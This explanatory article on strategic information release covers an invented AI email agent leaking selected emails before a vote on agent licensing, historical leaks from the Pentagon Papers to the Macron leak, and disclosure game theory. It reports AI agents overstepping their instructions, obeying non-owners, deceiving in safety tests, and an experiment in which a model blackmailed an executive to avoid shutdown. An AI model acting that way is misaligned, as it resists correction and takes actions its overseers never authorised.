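# Strategic information release as a tool an AI could use to shift public opinion

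## What is strategic information release?

Strategic information release means making selected information public to change what people believe or what a government decides. The information may be entirely true. Officials, activists and intelligence services have all done this, often with leaked documents. Companies now let AI systems read their correspondence and send messages on their behalf, so an AI system could in principle carry out such a release, or even decide on one itself.

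In an invented example, a technology company connects an AI agent to its staff email to sort messages and draft replies. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or publishing pages, over many steps. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it, here the company. Parliament is about to vote on a law that would require companies to get a licence before letting agents act without human approval. Six days before the vote, the agent sends 400 of the 200,000 messages on the mail server to reporters at three newspapers.

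All 400 messages are genuine. In them, the company's managers discuss how they helped draft the law and how hard it will be for their smaller rivals to comply. The newspapers report that a large firm wrote the law to suit itself, and support for the law drops. The 400 include none of the several hundred other messages on the server in which the company's engineers argue, with examples, that unsupervised agents are dangerous and that the country needs the law.

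### The terms

The 200,000 messages are the archive, the full set of documents a releaser draws from, which the public usually never sees. Releasing 400 of them and withholding the rest is selective disclosure. It is also strategic release if whoever picked the messages did so to change beliefs or the vote. A naive reader treats the 400 as a fair sample of the archive and concludes that the whole company sees the law as a weapon against its rivals.

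If the agent had sent everything, it would have been a mass leak, an unauthorised release too large for any one reader to go through. In a hack-and-leak operation, by contrast, someone breaks into a system to take documents, then publishes them for political effect. Shires (2019) argued in *Hack-and-Leak Operations* that these operations deserve their own category because researchers had split the subject in two. Cybersecurity specialists studied the break-in and set the public debate aside, while media scholars studied the leaked material without considering how it was obtained.

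The agent in the invented case did not break into anything, because the company had given it access. In practice, it can be hard to tell a break-in from a leak by someone with access. *The Simulation of Scandal* (2020) notes that journalists or lawyers may obscure a break-in for legal reasons, and that victims may claim to have been hacked to avoid scrutiny or support an insurance claim. The company in the invented case would have an obvious interest in announcing that outsiders had hijacked its agent.

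Now suppose someone had rewritten four of the 400 messages. That would be a tainted leak, a release of mostly genuine documents in which some are altered or forged. The term comes from *Tainted Leaks* (Hulcoop, Scott-Railton et al., 2017), which used it for false information planted in a larger set of authentic stolen data. A reporter who checks twenty messages and finds them all genuine will probably trust the rest.

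Two more terms concern who is behind a release. A covert influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion that hides who is running it. One unsigned email to three newspapers hardly counts as coordinated, but if forty accounts in the names of invented citizens then circulate the stories, the term starts to apply. Attribution means establishing who carried out an act, on whose instructions, and how certain those findings are.

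### Disinformation, whistleblowing and official publication

The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* sorts harmful content by falseness and intent. Misinformation is false but shared without meaning harm. Disinformation is false, and the person sharing it knows this and means harm. Mal-information is genuine material shared to cause harm, often by making private material public. Only mal-information could describe the 400 emails, although many people would call them disinformation. First Draft's *Information disorder* gives selected emails from a hacked political campaign as an example of mal-information.

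Even mal-information differs slightly from strategic release, because it requires an intent to harm, and a releaser may sincerely believe that everyone will be better off if the law fails. Strategic release requires an intent to change beliefs or decisions, whether or not each item is true, so it can include forgeries and overlap with disinformation. But a fact-checker who finds that all 400 emails are genuine has only ruled out forgery, and still doesn't know why someone chose them.

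Whistleblowing is harder to separate from strategic release. The law only partly supports the distinction that a whistleblower wants to stop wrongdoing and answers for the disclosure, while a strategic releaser wants a particular decision and may answer to nobody. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned of through their work, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. Those who go public generally qualify if they first reported through the proper channels and no appropriate action followed in time, or if they had good reason to go straight to the public, such as an imminent danger to the public interest. Member states must also provide penalties for people who knowingly disclose false information.

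None of these tests depends on the person's purpose. The European Union states in the directive's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, that a reporting person's motives should be irrelevant to protection. Someone who chooses to expose a real breach in the week of a vote because of the vote can therefore be both a whistleblower and a strategic releaser. The recitals also withhold protection from people who knowingly report "wrong or misleading information", but the article on penalties covers only false information. This leaves some doubt about someone who picks true documents in order to mislead.

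Accountability is a stronger difference between the two. The directive defines a reporting person as a natural person, so the invented AI agent could not qualify, however serious the wrongdoing it exposed. (Managers' lobbying over a draft law is probably not a breach anyway.) A human whistleblower can also lose their job and faces penalties for lying.

Some researchers would still like AI systems to report misconduct. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on AI systems working inside AI companies, proposes giving them approved reporting channels and training them to use those channels. A reviewer could then weigh a report against the rest of the evidence before anyone acted on it. An AI system that sends information to three newspapers in the week of a vote is not using an approved channel. The essay leaves open whether a system should contact outsiders when it has no such channel.

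In official publication, an organisation releases its own documents under its own name through a formal process. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a study of leaks from the executive branch of the US government, found a wide range of disclosures between official publication and a true leak. Its working definition of a leak is a targeted disclosure of confidential information by a government insider to a member of the media, made outside any formal process and with an expectation of anonymity. The information must be of a kind that law, policy or convention generally keeps from release.

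Some disclosures that look like this come from the president or on the president's orders, and Pozen calls these "plants". Most lie somewhere in between. For example, an official may talk to a reporter about a subject her agency lets her discuss, but nobody has cleared what she discloses. Pozen calls these half-authorised disclosures "pleaks". Leading journalists say they often cannot tell what kind of permission a source has. An operator that tells its agent to "handle the press on the licensing law" puts the agent in much the same position as that official.

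Several of these labels can apply to one act because each describes a different aspect of it. "Tainted" concerns whether the documents are genuine, "hack-and-leak" how someone got hold of them, and "plant" who gave permission. "Strategic" concerns purpose, and an act can have more than one. Pozen borrows a list of leakers' motives that includes vanity, grudges, exposing abuses, and wanting to help or hurt a policy. He notes that one leaker may have several of these motives, some of them unconscious.

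A strategic releaser can be open about the purpose. Coleman, in *The Public Interest Hack*, describes hackers who break into companies and say openly that they want to expose wrongdoing. She distinguishes them from groups that advertise the break-in but conceal their purpose. Both kinds publish to change something, but the concealed kind is harder to detect.

### Five choices

Anyone planning a release has five things to decide: what to take, what to publish, how much, when, and through whom.

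The material the releaser takes limits what anyone can later learn from the release. The agent in the invented example had access only to email, so it could not have released telephone calls or conversations in corridors. It might have copied the whole server, or only the messages it found by searching for the name of the law. If it copied only the search results, even the agent does not know what the other messages would have added.

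By "selection", most people mean the choice of what to publish. In this case, that choice left out the engineers. People other than the releaser may also make this choice. If newspapers receive 400 messages and print twelve, the public sees only what reporters chose, for their own reasons, from what the releaser had already selected.

The releaser separately decides how much to release, since a small release and a large one can have the same slant. Five emails make one news story, and reporters can read every one closely. A team can read 400 in a day or two. With 200,000, reporters would have to rely on keyword searches or on whatever guide the releaser supplied.

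The timing of a release affects both whether it can change a decision and who has a chance to respond. The 400 emails could not have changed the vote if they had been sent a month after it. Sending them six days before the vote gave newspapers enough time to publish, but perhaps left the company too little time to find the engineers' messages, clear them with its lawyers and persuade a reporter to read them.

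The last choice is the channel, which covers both the outlet and the identity the releaser presents to it. The four hack-and-leak operations compared in *The Simulation of Scandal* differed in both. Three reached the public through established newspapers and one through a tabloid. In some, the leakers posed as activists, and the intermediaries allegedly involved included public relations agencies. The label also matters, because the word "leak" suggests to readers that the material is authentic. The invented agent could have posted the emails on its own website, where few people would have looked, or sent them to an opponent of the law in parliament, whose interest in the matter everyone would have recognised.

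### Three possible authors

The 400 emails left the company through an AI agent, which is consistent with three quite different accounts of who was behind the release.

In one account, an employee who dislikes the law used the agent as a tool, telling it what to search for and where to send the results. The person need not work for the operator. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers probed AI agents for weaknesses, some agents complied with people who were not their owners. Familiar kinds of evidence would support this account, such as the instruction itself, a login record, or earlier contact with the reporters. The person may also have played only a partial role, as apparently happened when an AI system ran a smear campaign against a software developer who had refused to add AI-generated code to his project. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports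 that a human was at least partly behind that campaign.

Another possible explanation is that the agent went beyond its instructions. Suppose a press officer, proud of the company's role, told the agent to get as much coverage as possible of the managers' part in the law before the vote. Nobody mentioned internal email, but the agent picked the messages most likely to interest reporters and sent them. This would explain the subject, the date and the absence of the engineers, even if nobody wanted the law to fail.

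Real agents have overstepped in comparable ways. The UK's AI Security Institute says the deception in the British tests was a by-product of the agent pursuing its assigned goal, and that nobody had specifically instructed it to deceive. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes an agent that posted advice on an internal forum without authorisation. An employee who followed the advice exposed sensitive data to unauthorised colleagues for nearly two hours. The article gives no evidence of a purpose behind the post. To support this version of the invented case, an investigator would want the press officer's instruction, a full log of the agent's steps, and ideally a rerun in which the same instruction led to the same conduct.

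The remaining possibility is an AI system pursuing its own aim. The licensing law would restrict what agents may do, so a system that wanted to keep its freedom of action would have a reason to want the law defeated. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes an experiment with a similar setting, in which researchers gave the company's model Claude control of an email account with access to all of a fictional firm's emails. Claude read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This was blackmail of one man in a scenario built by researchers, which is quite different from a campaign to sway a vote. Later evidence will have to show whether AI systems have lasting aims about policy.

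This third account would need a different kind of proof, because a log of the 400 emails might look much the same whether the agent was overdoing its task or serving a purpose that nobody gave it. Investigators could check whether agents built on the same model also released material damaging to the law while doing unrelated jobs for other companies. If they did, the press officer's instruction would no longer explain the pattern, but investigators would still have to rule out a person who had instructed all of those agents.

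A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The suspicious-looking release date is about equally probable under all three accounts, so the ratio between any two of them is close to one and the date does little to distinguish them. A message from an employee telling the agent to send the emails is far more probable if a person was using the agent as a tool than if not.

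An interviewee told Scientific American that people must answer for what agents do, since people create them and give them their tasks. On that view, the operator may be responsible under any of the three accounts, but the public would still not know who chose the messages.

In the invented case, everybody notices a leak. Someone outside the company would recognize it as a strategic release only if they learned that the engineers' messages exist and asked why none of them came out. To show whether an AI system or someone else was responsible, they would need the agent's instructions and logs. The company holds the messages, instructions and logs, and it has its own reasons for preferring one answer to another.

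## What did past leaks and selective disclosures look like?

With real leaks, as in the invented case, the public usually sees only what was released and has to guess at the rest. In a few older cases, the missing material has since become public.

### Insiders who chose what to release

The Pentagon Papers were a secret 47-volume Defense Department history of American decisions on Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the study and turned against the war, copied it, and The New York Times began printing articles and excerpts in June 1971. Aftergood (2010), in *Wikileaks*, points out that Ellsberg held back four volumes on diplomatic negotiations, which he judged too sensitive to release at that time. The public could not read those volumes in full until 2002.

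Ellsberg released about nine-tenths of the archive's volumes. As far as anyone knows, he withheld the rest out of caution, not to win an argument. But the withheld volumes covered negotiations, where readers would look for signs that the government had tried to end the war, so omitting them could have biased readers' view of the government even if he meant well. The newspaper then made its own, much narrower selection from some 7,000 pages. Ellsberg acknowledged his part within weeks and never hid that he wanted the war to stop.

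Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied far more than she could have read. In 2010 she sent military records and about 251,000 cables between the State Department and its embassies to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. That July, WikiLeaks published a large set of the military records about the war in Afghanistan. It held some files back for review, but the released files named Afghans who had helped American forces. Aftergood reports that Rush Holt, a congressman who had long complained that the government classified too much, read some of the files and concluded that the release "could indeed cause real harm to real people".

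WikiLeaks handled the cables differently, working from November 2010 with several newspapers, including The Guardian, The New York Times and Der Spiegel. Their reporters chose which cables to publish and removed names that might put someone in danger. The first batch held a few hundred cables. In 2011, a book by two Guardian journalists printed a password that turned out to open an encrypted copy of the whole file, which was already circulating online. That September, WikiLeaks published all the cables with the names left in, so the selective disclosure became a mass leak, mostly by accident.

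Even the full set of cables left out the most sensitive diplomacy, because the network Manning used did not carry top-secret cables. The Army had arrested her six months before the newspapers began their series. It is rare for the authorities to catch the source of a leak before most of the public has seen the documents.

The Facebook Papers are closest in subject to the invented case. Frances Haugen, a product manager at the company, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion before she left in 2021. She gave them first to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories based on them that September without naming her. About three weeks later she identified herself on television, and two days after that she testified to a US Senate subcommittee. A group of other news organisations then received redacted copies and published their own stories in late October.

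Haugen openly sought regulation. She filed complaints with the US securities regulator, urged senators to act, and appeared before a British parliamentary committee examining a draft online safety law. Facebook replied that nobody could draw fair conclusions about it from a curated selection out of millions of documents. This was logically correct, but only Facebook could have shown what a fair sample looked like, and its main response was to make its own selection by publishing two of the disputed research presentations with its annotations.

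### Break-ins by people in disguise

In November 2009, somebody posted online roughly 1,000 emails and other files from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, a British centre that studies past temperatures. Governments were due to meet in Copenhagen the following month to negotiate a climate agreement. An anonymous note with the files described them as a random selection. Opponents of climate action used the files to attack the scientists and their conclusions.

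Two years later, shortly before another climate summit, the same anonymous source posted about 5,000 more emails. This time the source wrote that they had chosen the emails by keyword search and that some 220,000 others remained encrypted. If that figure is right, the first release contained less than half of one percent of the emails. A random sample of anyone's email would consist largely of routine messages, such as those arranging meetings. In 2009 readers could not have checked the claim that the selection was random, because no outsider knew how large the archive was.

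The local police closed their investigation in 2012 without naming a suspect. Uren (2024) writes in *How Hack and Leak Shapes Public Policy* that observers have suggested Russian state hackers, oil interests and climate sceptics as culprits. He thinks Indian hack-for-hire firms are unlikely culprits because they seem to have started work only around 2013.

In May 2015, while Saudi Arabia was fighting in Yemen, the Iranian news agency Fars reported that a previously obscure group called the "Yemen Cyber Army" had hacked the Saudi foreign ministry and released thousands of documents. The ministry admitted to a limited attack. A month later, WikiLeaks announced a much larger release. BuzzFeed News' *Meet The Mysterious New Hacker Army Freaking Out The Middle East* put it at roughly one million cables, though WikiLeaks said it had more than half a million documents. Their contents ranged from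 Saudi funding of Islamist groups to a request by one of Osama bin Laden's sons for his father's death certificate. WikiLeaks credited the group with the hack but did not call it the source of the documents.

Researchers still disagree about who was behind the name. Shires suggested in 2019 that the affair might have been a trial run by the Russian actors who later hacked the Democratic Party. *Attributing digital covert action* (2024) treats the release as part of a larger campaign and attributes at least one component of that campaign to Iranian intelligence. Its evidence includes a leak website that an Iranian had registered. Someone using an email address linked to that person had also visited the newspaper Al-Hayat's website at least four days before the group defaced it. Both accounts could be true if different services handled different parts, but nobody has shown that they did.

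The best-known hack-and-leak operation followed in 2016. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, broke into the Democratic National Committee's network and the email account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. WikiLeaks published nearly 20,000 of the committee's emails on July 22, three days before the convention that nominated Clinton. It began publishing Podesta's emails on October 7, within an hour after a damaging recording of her opponent, Donald Trump, came out. It released more of them almost daily until the election, for a total of more than 50,000.

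So much of Podesta's mailbox was public that the important choices were whose mail to release and on which day. US intelligence agencies reported in January 2017 that Russia had also collected material on some Republican targets but had not conducted a comparable disclosure campaign. Someone who read every Podesta email would not have learned this from them.

The GRU also ran two public fronts, Guccifer 2.0 and DCLeaks, which posed as independent activists and dealt with reporters directly. According to an account in the Taipei Times, they matched documents to outlets. DCLeaks offered a reporter at the Daily Caller, a right-leaning site, password-protected access to the emails of former secretary of state Colin Powell. Guccifer 2.0 offered a writer at the conspiracy site InfoWars Democratic plans for attacking Trump's campaign manager. The writer suspected the aim was to muddy the accusations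 and turned the documents down. He had come to think the fronts chose people by "who would best carry the story the way they wanted it carried".

Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a Romanian hacker, was not an especially good disguise. A reporter at the technology site Motherboard tested the persona on basic Romanian and on the technical details of the hack, and it failed both tests. But for some time such doubts stayed mostly among security specialists. The Daily Caller's reporter said he had been unaware of the alleged Russian links when he wrote about Powell's emails, according to the Taipei Times. The US government formally blamed Russia in October 2016, on the same day the Podesta release began, and indicted twelve GRU officers in July 2018.

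### The Macron leak and the French election rules

On May 5, 2017, two days before the final round of the French presidential election, someone posted 15 gigabytes of data stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. The data included 21,075 emails, which hackers got by breaking into the accounts of at least five of Macron's colleagues. None of the documents came from Macron himself. *The “Macron Leaks” Operation* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2019) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of that evening.

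Links to the leaked Macron files appeared on the file-sharing site PasteBin at 7:59 p.m. and on the message board 4chan at 8:35. Activists of the American alt-right, a far-right movement, had posted them on Twitter by 8:47. French supporters of Marine Le Pen, Macron's opponent, began to spread them only after WikiLeaks tweeted a link at 9:31. The hashtag reached 47,000 tweets in three and a half hours, with help from automated accounts. The release was a tainted leak, since it included some altered messages. One folder's title suggested recent files on Macron, but the folder held old papers about other people.

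French law forbids candidates from making public statements or giving interviews from midnight on Friday until the last polls close at 8 p.m. on Sunday. Jeangène Vilmer believes the leakers timed the leak around this 44-hour silence. Macron could not defend himself, the mainstream press could not examine the documents, and Twitter became the main place to discuss them.

Macron's campaign had a few hours to respond before the pre-election silence began. Shortly before midnight it confirmed the hack and warned that forgeries were mixed in with real documents. The next day France's election-campaign commission asked news organisations not to publish the contents and reminded them that spreading false information could be a crime. Le Monde announced that it would hold its reporting until after the vote. The silence that kept Macron from answering therefore also kept the leakers from getting the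 coverage in established outlets that Guccifer 2.0 had worked hard for.

The leak was a weak test of the French rules, though other governments may be tempted to copy them because of it. According to Jeangène Vilmer, the original files contained nothing incriminating, and the operation failed partly because of luck, structural features of French politics and the campaign's preparation. If the emails had revealed a real crime, the pre-election silence would have kept voters from hearing about it from any major newspaper before they voted.

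Jeangène Vilmer thought Russian intelligence was most likely behind the 2017 hack of Emmanuel Macron's campaign, and that the American alt-right was most likely responsible for much of the leak's spread. In 2020 the United States charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the operation, and in 2025 France publicly blamed the GRU too.

### A leak allegedly aimed at lawsuits

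Another alleged operation targeted campaigners who were trying to get an oil company into court. Unlike an election, that process has no date that everyone knows, and it can run for decades.

In January 2016, climate advocates and lawyers met in Manhattan to discuss how to hold ExxonMobil accountable for climate change. About a month later, one of them, Kert Davies, received an email, apparently from Facebook, that read "you have 5 poke". Similar messages followed, and he clicked some of the links before he grew suspicious and asked his colleagues whether they were getting strange emails too (Beaumont, 2026, *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked*). A Justice Department investigation eventually confirmed that hackers had successfully targeted more than 100 victims, including the group of Exxon critics (Beaumont, 2026, *US Trial Could Reveal Who Paid Hackers To Target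 Exxon Climate Critics*).

That same year, a private email about the Manhattan meeting appeared in the press. One stated aim was to convince the public that ExxonMobil was a "corrupt institution". The email also raised the prospect of legal action by state attorneys general, several of whom were starting to investigate the company. ExxonMobil and some Republican lawmakers cited the email as evidence that activists and prosecutors had colluded. NPR's *The U.S. is trying to unravel a hacking plot that targeted climate* (2025) reports that federal prosecutors later said news stories based on the stolen material appeared "designed to undermine" the state investigations, and that the company's lawyers had then used those stories in court.

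This would be a longer route than in any of the other cases, from a stolen mailbox to a newspaper and then to a legal brief. A judge who reads a press article in a filing has no particular reason to ask how the reporter got the email.

Much of the case remains unproven. Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator, pleaded guilty to hacking and fraud charges, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to more than six years in prison. Prosecutors did not say who they believed had hired him to target the activists. They have also charged Amit Forlit, another Israeli investigator. A lawyer for the US government told a London court that there was a "strong circumstantial case" that Forlit had passed Azari a list of at least 128 targets. The lawyer alleged that the targets came from a Washington lobbying firm acting for a large oil company then based in Irving, Texas, but named neither company. Forlit's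 own lawyer named both, writing that the hacking "is alleged to have been commissioned by DCI Group", a lobbying firm that represented ExxonMobil.

DCI calls the allegations "false and unsubstantiated" and says it directs its staff and consultants to obey the law. ExxonMobil says it has not been involved in any hacking, knows of none, and condemns any that occurred. Uren cites a Reuters report in which an unnamed source said the FBI had found that DCI shared the material with ExxonMobil before leaking it. But in early 2025, NPR found no indication that the Justice Department had investigated ExxonMobil in the case.

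Forlit lost his fight against extradition in March 2026. *Accused hacker of climate activists extradited to US for trial* (Clark, 2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty in New York to wire fraud and two conspiracy charges, and left custody on a $1 million bond. He was still awaiting trial in October 2026, according to SEJ's *The Israeli Private Eye at the Heart of a Climate Hacking Scandal* (2026). His lawyer had argued that the prosecution was partly a political attempt to pursue ExxonMobil. That claim is harder to believe now, because the administration that won his extradition has tried to block climate lawsuits against oil companies.

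### The cases side by side

| Case | What came out, and from how much | Who selected | Timing | Channel | Source established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | 43 of 47 volumes | Ellsberg, then newspapers | During the Vietnam War | Newspapers | Within weeks |
| Diplomatic cables, 2010–11 | A few hundred at first, finally all of about 251,000 | WikiLeaks and newspapers, until the full release | No single event | Newspapers with WikiLeaks, then WikiLeaks alone | Before the newspaper series began |
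| Climate-science emails, 2009 | About 1,000 emails, perhaps under 0.5% | Unknown | Month before the Copenhagen summit | Anonymous posts online | Never |
| Saudi documents, 2015 | Thousands, then a far larger WikiLeaks release; archive size unknown | Unknown, then WikiLeaks | During the war in Yemen | Iranian news agency, then WikiLeaks | Disputed; one component of the wider campaign attributed to Iran |
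| Democratic Party and Podesta emails, 2016 | Nearly 20,000 in July, over 50,000 from October; archive size unknown | GRU, WikiLeaks, reporters | Before the convention, then the last month of the campaign | False activists, WikiLeaks, news outlets | US accusation in 2016, indictment in 2018 |
| Macron leak, 2017 | 21,075 emails and other files; archive size unknown | The leakers | Two days before the vote | Message boards and Twitter | US charges in 2020, French accusation in 2025 |
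| Facebook Papers, 2021 | Tens of thousands of pages, from millions of documents | Haugen, then reporters | While legislators considered new rules | Newspaper, regulator, legislators, then other outlets | About three weeks |
| Emails of climate activists, 2016 | Unknown | Unproven | During state investigations of ExxonMobil | Press, then court filings | Azari convicted; who commissioned it is unproven |

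### How a release discredits its target

Shires argues that hack-and-leak operations work by delegitimising the target, which means making an audience doubt that the target deserves trust or authority. Their success depends on the technical character of the operation, the social and political setting, and the audience. In *The Simulation of Scandal*, he adds that a scandal needs a gap between the standards people hold the target to and what the documents show it doing.

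The 2009 emails fit this well. A climate sceptic could have disputed the temperature record with other data, but the emails moved the argument to whether the scientists were honest. The alleged operation against the climate activists also fits, because the US government says its purpose was to undermine "the integrity of civil investigations" into the oil company. If the people investigating ExxonMobil looked like conspirators, nobody needed to show that the company had told the truth about climate change. The Macron leak lacked a gap of this kind. The leakers had thousands of genuine emails but added forgeries, apparently because they found so little in the real ones.

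The setting and the audience can matter more than how serious the documents are. *The Simulation of Scandal* notes that a former forensic photographer smuggled out records of torture and murder in Syrian jails, but the response stalled, as it had for the war's other crimes. Leaked American diplomatic cables fed Tunisian anger at a corrupt elite shortly before the Arab Spring uprisings, although Tunisia's rulers were not the obvious target of a State Department leak. Someone choosing what to release would have had trouble predicting either result.

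Shires's argument has two problems. First, the Pentagon Papers and the Facebook Papers discredited their targets in the same way, and nobody broke into anything to get them, so delegitimisation does little to distinguish hack-and-leak operations as a separate category. Second, the claim is hard to refute because almost any damaging document can be said to delegitimise somebody. It is more useful as a prediction that releasers will choose material about the conduct of particular people over material about whether a policy works. The 400 emails in the invented case fit that prediction, because they concern the managers' motives and contain nothing on whether unsupervised agents are safe.

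### When the hack becomes the story

Shires also argues that these operations simulate scandal, by which he means that someone sets out to direct public moral judgement against a target, whether or not the documents are genuine. He borrows the Arabic terms *kāshif* for the one who reveals and *makshūf* for the one whose secrets are revealed. The releaser risks becoming the *makshūf* if reporters grow more interested in the break-in than in the documents, because the hacker then has to explain the break-in.

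Shires tested this on four leaks in US politics between 2016 and 2019. Various people publicly blamed the leaks on Gulf governments, which all denied it. The targets were Farhad Azima, an aviation businessman; Yusuf Al-Otaiba, the United Arab Emirates' ambassador in Washington; Elliott Broidy, a Republican lobbyist; and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. For each case, Shires took up to 50 top Google results and judged from the headlines whether each article emphasized the hack or the leaked content. Coverage of Al-Otaiba was mainly about the content, coverage of Bezos was mainly about the hack, and coverage of Azima and Broidy was split roughly evenly.

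*The Simulation of Scandal* offers two main explanations, that a false activist identity may keep attention on the leaked documents and that a vigorous response from the target may pull it away. The paper's evidence seems to favor the second, because leakers used activist identities against both Al-Otaiba and Broidy, yet the coverage differed. Al-Otaiba mostly played down the emails, whereas Broidy filed lawsuits and hired investigators. Bezos went further and published the embarrassing facts himself, with an account of how someone had tried to blackmail him. The second explanation is still only a reasonable hunch, since it rests on four cases and one researcher's judgment of headlines.

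The Wall Street Journal, using documents from a federal investigation, reported that the brother of Jeff Bezos's partner had supplied the messages to the tabloid that printed them. A hack may also have happened, or the tabloid may have had two sources. The hack could dominate the coverage even though no one had established that the leak came from it.

Outside the Gulf cases, attention has shifted most clearly from the leaked material to the leakers when journalists knew early who the leakers were. After Russian-linked hackers stole files from the US Anti-Doping Agency in 2016, they offered them to the Associated Press under the name Fancy Bears. The reporters wrote about the hackers instead, according to the Taipei Times. The German magazine Der Spiegel then accepted the hackers' offer, reporting on athletes' requests for medical exceptions and leaving the possible Russian link to its final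 lines. In France, the Twitter conversation about the Macron leak was mostly hostile to him on Friday. By Saturday, more of it was in French, and much of that mocked the leakers or linked them to Russia.

The Podesta emails are harder for Shires to explain. The US government had already accused Russia of the earlier Democratic hack when WikiLeaks began releasing them, yet reporters covered their contents for a month. Part of the reason may be that WikiLeaks released the emails in instalments. In the Gulf cases, coverage came in short bursts that resumed whenever new documents appeared, so someone who holds documents back can release them later to return attention to the content after each round of questions about the source. Journalists also have a ready argument for publishing, which Shires presents through David Kirkpatrick of The New York Times. He said, in effect, that a paper that refused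 information from anyone with an agenda would have nothing to print.

If public attention shifts from the leaked material to the hack only after the decision has been made, the shift does less harm to the releaser and little good for the target. If the prosecutors are right about the climate activists, the hack did become the story, but only years after the leaked material had gone into court filings. No one has ever identified a hacker behind the 2009 emails, so there has been nobody for the public to turn on.

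A release can also backfire without a hack. WikiLeaks left informants' names in the Afghan files it published in July 2010. The way it had published them quickly became a story of its own, and critics of secrecy such as Holt turned against it. Ellsberg withheld four volumes of the Pentagon Papers, which gave his critics less to use, but the government still prosecuted him. A judge dismissed the charges in 1973 after it emerged that men working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

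### Common features and differences

In most of these cases, at least two people or groups chose what to make public. Reporters could decline a document, as the InfoWars writer did, but they could not ask for one the releaser had withheld. The main exception is the final release of the cables, when WikiLeaks published everything it had and dropped the journalists' redactions.

Most of the releases also came around the time of a summit, vote, bill or something else the releaser could hope to affect. This connection in timing is weakest for the diplomatic cables and the Saudi documents. The Saudi documents appeared during a war, but no particular decision was due.

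Ellsberg withheld material to protect negotiations, and the newspapers did so to protect informants. The person who searched the climate scientists' mail by keyword has never had to explain what was left out. Ellsberg and Haugen publicly answered questions about what they had chosen and why, while the people behind the hack-and-leak operations either lied about who they were or said nothing.

Outsiders can now compare the selection with the full archive in only two of the eight cases. They can read all 47 volumes of the Pentagon Papers and the complete file of cables from which the newspapers chose. In 2013 the source of the climate emails sent a few bloggers the password for the remaining 220,000, but they never published the whole set.

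## How can true documents mislead?

Since around 1980, economists have studied how readers should judge documents that someone else has selected. They use games in which a sender cannot lie but can withhold information. The sender wants the reader to believe something favourable, whether or not it is true. The reader knows this and wants to reach the correct conclusion.

### When silence gives the sender away

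*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) uses one of the simplest versions. A computer draws a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and tells the sender. The sender either shows the number to the reader or stays silent, and the reader then guesses it. The reader earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher guess.

If every sender stayed silent, the reader would guess 3, the average, so a sender with a 4 or 5 would do better by showing it. Once those senders do so, silence can only mean 1, 2 or 3. The reader then guesses 2, which gives a sender with a 3 a reason to show it. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so senders with a 2 show it too. Only senders with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing it, and the reader takes silence to mean a 1.

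If readers always assumed the worst about whatever was missing, nobody could mislead them with true documents. Economists call this the unraveling result, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. But Jin and colleagues point out that most restaurants do not post their hygiene grades unless they have to, and that universities often publicise only the rankings in which they do well.

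Ronald Dye explained in 1985 that such failures can happen because the reader may not know whether the sender has anything to disclose. Suppose the sender gets no proof of the number in half of all rounds and can only stay silent. If senders with a 1 or 2 also stay silent, five in seven silences come from senders with no proof, and the average number behind a silence is about 2.6. Unraveling therefore stops partway, because a sender with a 3 should still show it but a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it.

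How much senders disclose depends on how likely they are to have proof. If they have it nine times in ten, the average among silent senders drops below 2, and only those with a 1 hide their proof. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) prove more generally, in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, that a sender who is more likely to hold evidence discloses more of it.

Readers of a leak are worse off than Dye's reader, who at least notices the silence. In the invented case, newspaper readers have no particular reason to wonder about the company's engineers, so they do not notice that the engineers' messages are missing.

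### Ten favourable documents

Suppose a developer holds test reports on a system. Each report is favourable with probability 0.6 if the system is safe and 0.4 if it is not, independently of the others. Before seeing any reports, a reader thinks the system is as likely to be safe as not. The developer publishes ten reports, all genuine and favourable.

A naive reader takes the ten reports at face value. Each favourable report is 1.5 times as probable if the system is safe as if it is unsafe, so the likelihood ratio for all ten is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Starting from even odds, the reader becomes 98% confident that the system is safe.

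Another reader knows that the developer picked the ten from 20 and would have published ten favourable reports whenever it had them, so this reader learns only that at least ten of the 20 were favourable. The probability of that is 0.872 if the system is safe and 0.245 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 3.6, which raises the reader's probability that the system is safe to 78%. If the developer picked from 1,000 reports, it was practically certain to find ten favourable ones whether or not the system is safe, and the reader should stay at about 50%.

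| Reports to pick from | Chance of at least ten favourable if safe | Same chance if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 58 | 98% |
| 15 | 0.403 | 0.034 | 12 | 92% |
| 20 | 0.872 | 0.245 | 3.6 | 78% |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0.824 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 50% |

The table assumes that the developer had room for only ten reports. If the reader knew that the developer would have published every favourable report it had, ten out of 20 would mean that the other ten were unfavourable. The two groups would cancel out, leaving the reader at 50%. Ten out of 1,000 would be strong evidence against the system. A limit on space, such as a newspaper column, therefore helps someone who selects reports, because it gives them an innocent explanation for publishing only ten.

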